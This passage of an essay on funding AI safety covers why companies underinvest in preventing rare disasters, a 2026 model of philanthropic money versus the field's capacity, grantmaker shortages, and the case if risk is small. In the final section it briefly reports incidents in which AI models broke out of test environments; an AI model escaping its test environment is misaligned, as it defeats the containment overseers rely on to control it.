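Developers lose customers if their systems are unreliable, and a serious accident could ruin a developer. Developers may therefore pay for much of the necessary safety work without help from donors or governments.

But a company doesn't bear the whole cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $1 trillion, the precaution is worth $20 million to the company's owners and $1 billion to everyone else. The owners therefore have no financial reason to pay for it.

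Competition makes this worse. Jones told Gilson that each developer can justify staying in the race by reasoning that slowing down alone would change little and that it might be safer than its rivals. He suggests a tax on the graphics chips used for AI to pay for safety research. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Liability would bring a company's interests closer to everyone else's, but no company could compensate for a catastrophe on the scale Jones considers.

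Companies therefore have the strongest commercial motive to fix faults that customers notice and can punish. That motive is a poor reason to expect enough work on rare disasters, or on research that mostly benefits competitors and the public.

### Whether the field can use more money

Even if more safety work would be valuable, there may be too few good projects and people to fund. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models this limit. It starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then estimates how much they can turn into cash, how much they will give away each year, and how much of that will go to AI safety in a strict sense. It then compares the result with how much the field could use well.

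| Year | Available for AI safety | What the field could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion (baseline) | – |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | – |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | $6.84 billion | all of it |
| 2035 | $6.84 billion | up to $14.86 billion |

The jump in 2028 occurs because the model assumes both groups of donors can sell large amounts of shares that year. The money the field can't use between 2028 and 2032 totals about $20 billion. PierreChuzeville stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that the results depend on share prices, donors' choices and how fast the field grows.

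The baseline of $0.22 billion for 2025 is much lower than the Funder Bulletin's $566 million, or the $507 million in the more consistent count of private donors. A stricter definition may explain some of the gap, since Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants alone came to $157 million. But if the right baseline is $507 million and the field's capacity grows at the same rate, the field could use about $2.1 billion in 2028, or 31 per cent of the available money instead of 13 per cent. At the model's later growth rate of roughly 49 per cent a year, it could use all the available money by about 2031, two years earlier than with the lower baseline, and the unused money would fall to around $10 billion.

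A higher baseline therefore reduces the size and length of the capacity shortage but doesn't eliminate it. Funders' plans also already exceed the model's figures for its early years. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, more than double the model's figure for the whole field in 2027. But commitments don't prove that recipients can use the money well.

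Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving quoted in the blog The Counterfactual, says his team tripled both its staff and its grants in a year while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. This is the funder's judgement of its own work, but it suggests that the team hadn't run out of good projects. Hazell says the limit is often the number of people who can assess grants. The Counterfactual puts that number at 30 to 60 across the whole field.

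Money can ease such shortages, but slowly. Funders can train more grantmakers, buy computing for independent researchers, and hire senior people from AI companies at the $500,000 to $1 million a year that many already earn. A thousand such hires would cost up to $1 billion a year in pay alone. It is harder to know whether a thousand suitable people would move, and how long it would take to build organisations for them.

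The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars, but that media campaigns and politics could, because both already have the people and companies to spend it. In support of the point about politics, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favouring AI safety became a major source of campaign money before the November 2026 elections. However, being able to spend money quickly doesn't mean the spending will achieve much. For example, *The AI Doc*, a film about AI risk with an Oscar-winning director, took only about $713,000 in American cinemas.

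Safety can be underfunded even when the field is short of capacity. The shortage means that the amount donors can usefully give this year may be far below the best amount in ten years, and that some of the money should go to building the field first.

### If the risk is small

Some experts think the danger is too small to justify much extra spending. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, declined to sign an open letter in October 2026 that called for stricter safeguards and independent oversight. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, he said recent incidents, in which AI models broke out of test environments, came mainly from engineering mistakes rather than an existential threat.

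If he is right, the case for spending a large share of GDP disappears. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, Jones's equation puts the best amount to spend at zero, even without the correction for cost. Better engineering would still be worth paying for, but companies have stronger commercial reasons to fix ordinary mistakes than to prevent rare catastrophes.

The usual reply is that the researchers in Jones's survey gave much higher estimates. Those estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, so the disagreement can't be settled by a survey. But a person can give some weight to both views. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent faces an average risk of 0.5 per cent. At that level, doubling 2025 safety spending is worthwhile if it removes one part in 10,000 of the risk. At an average risk of 0.001 per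 cent, it would have to remove one part in 20, and it is much harder to believe that an extra $1.65 billion would do that.
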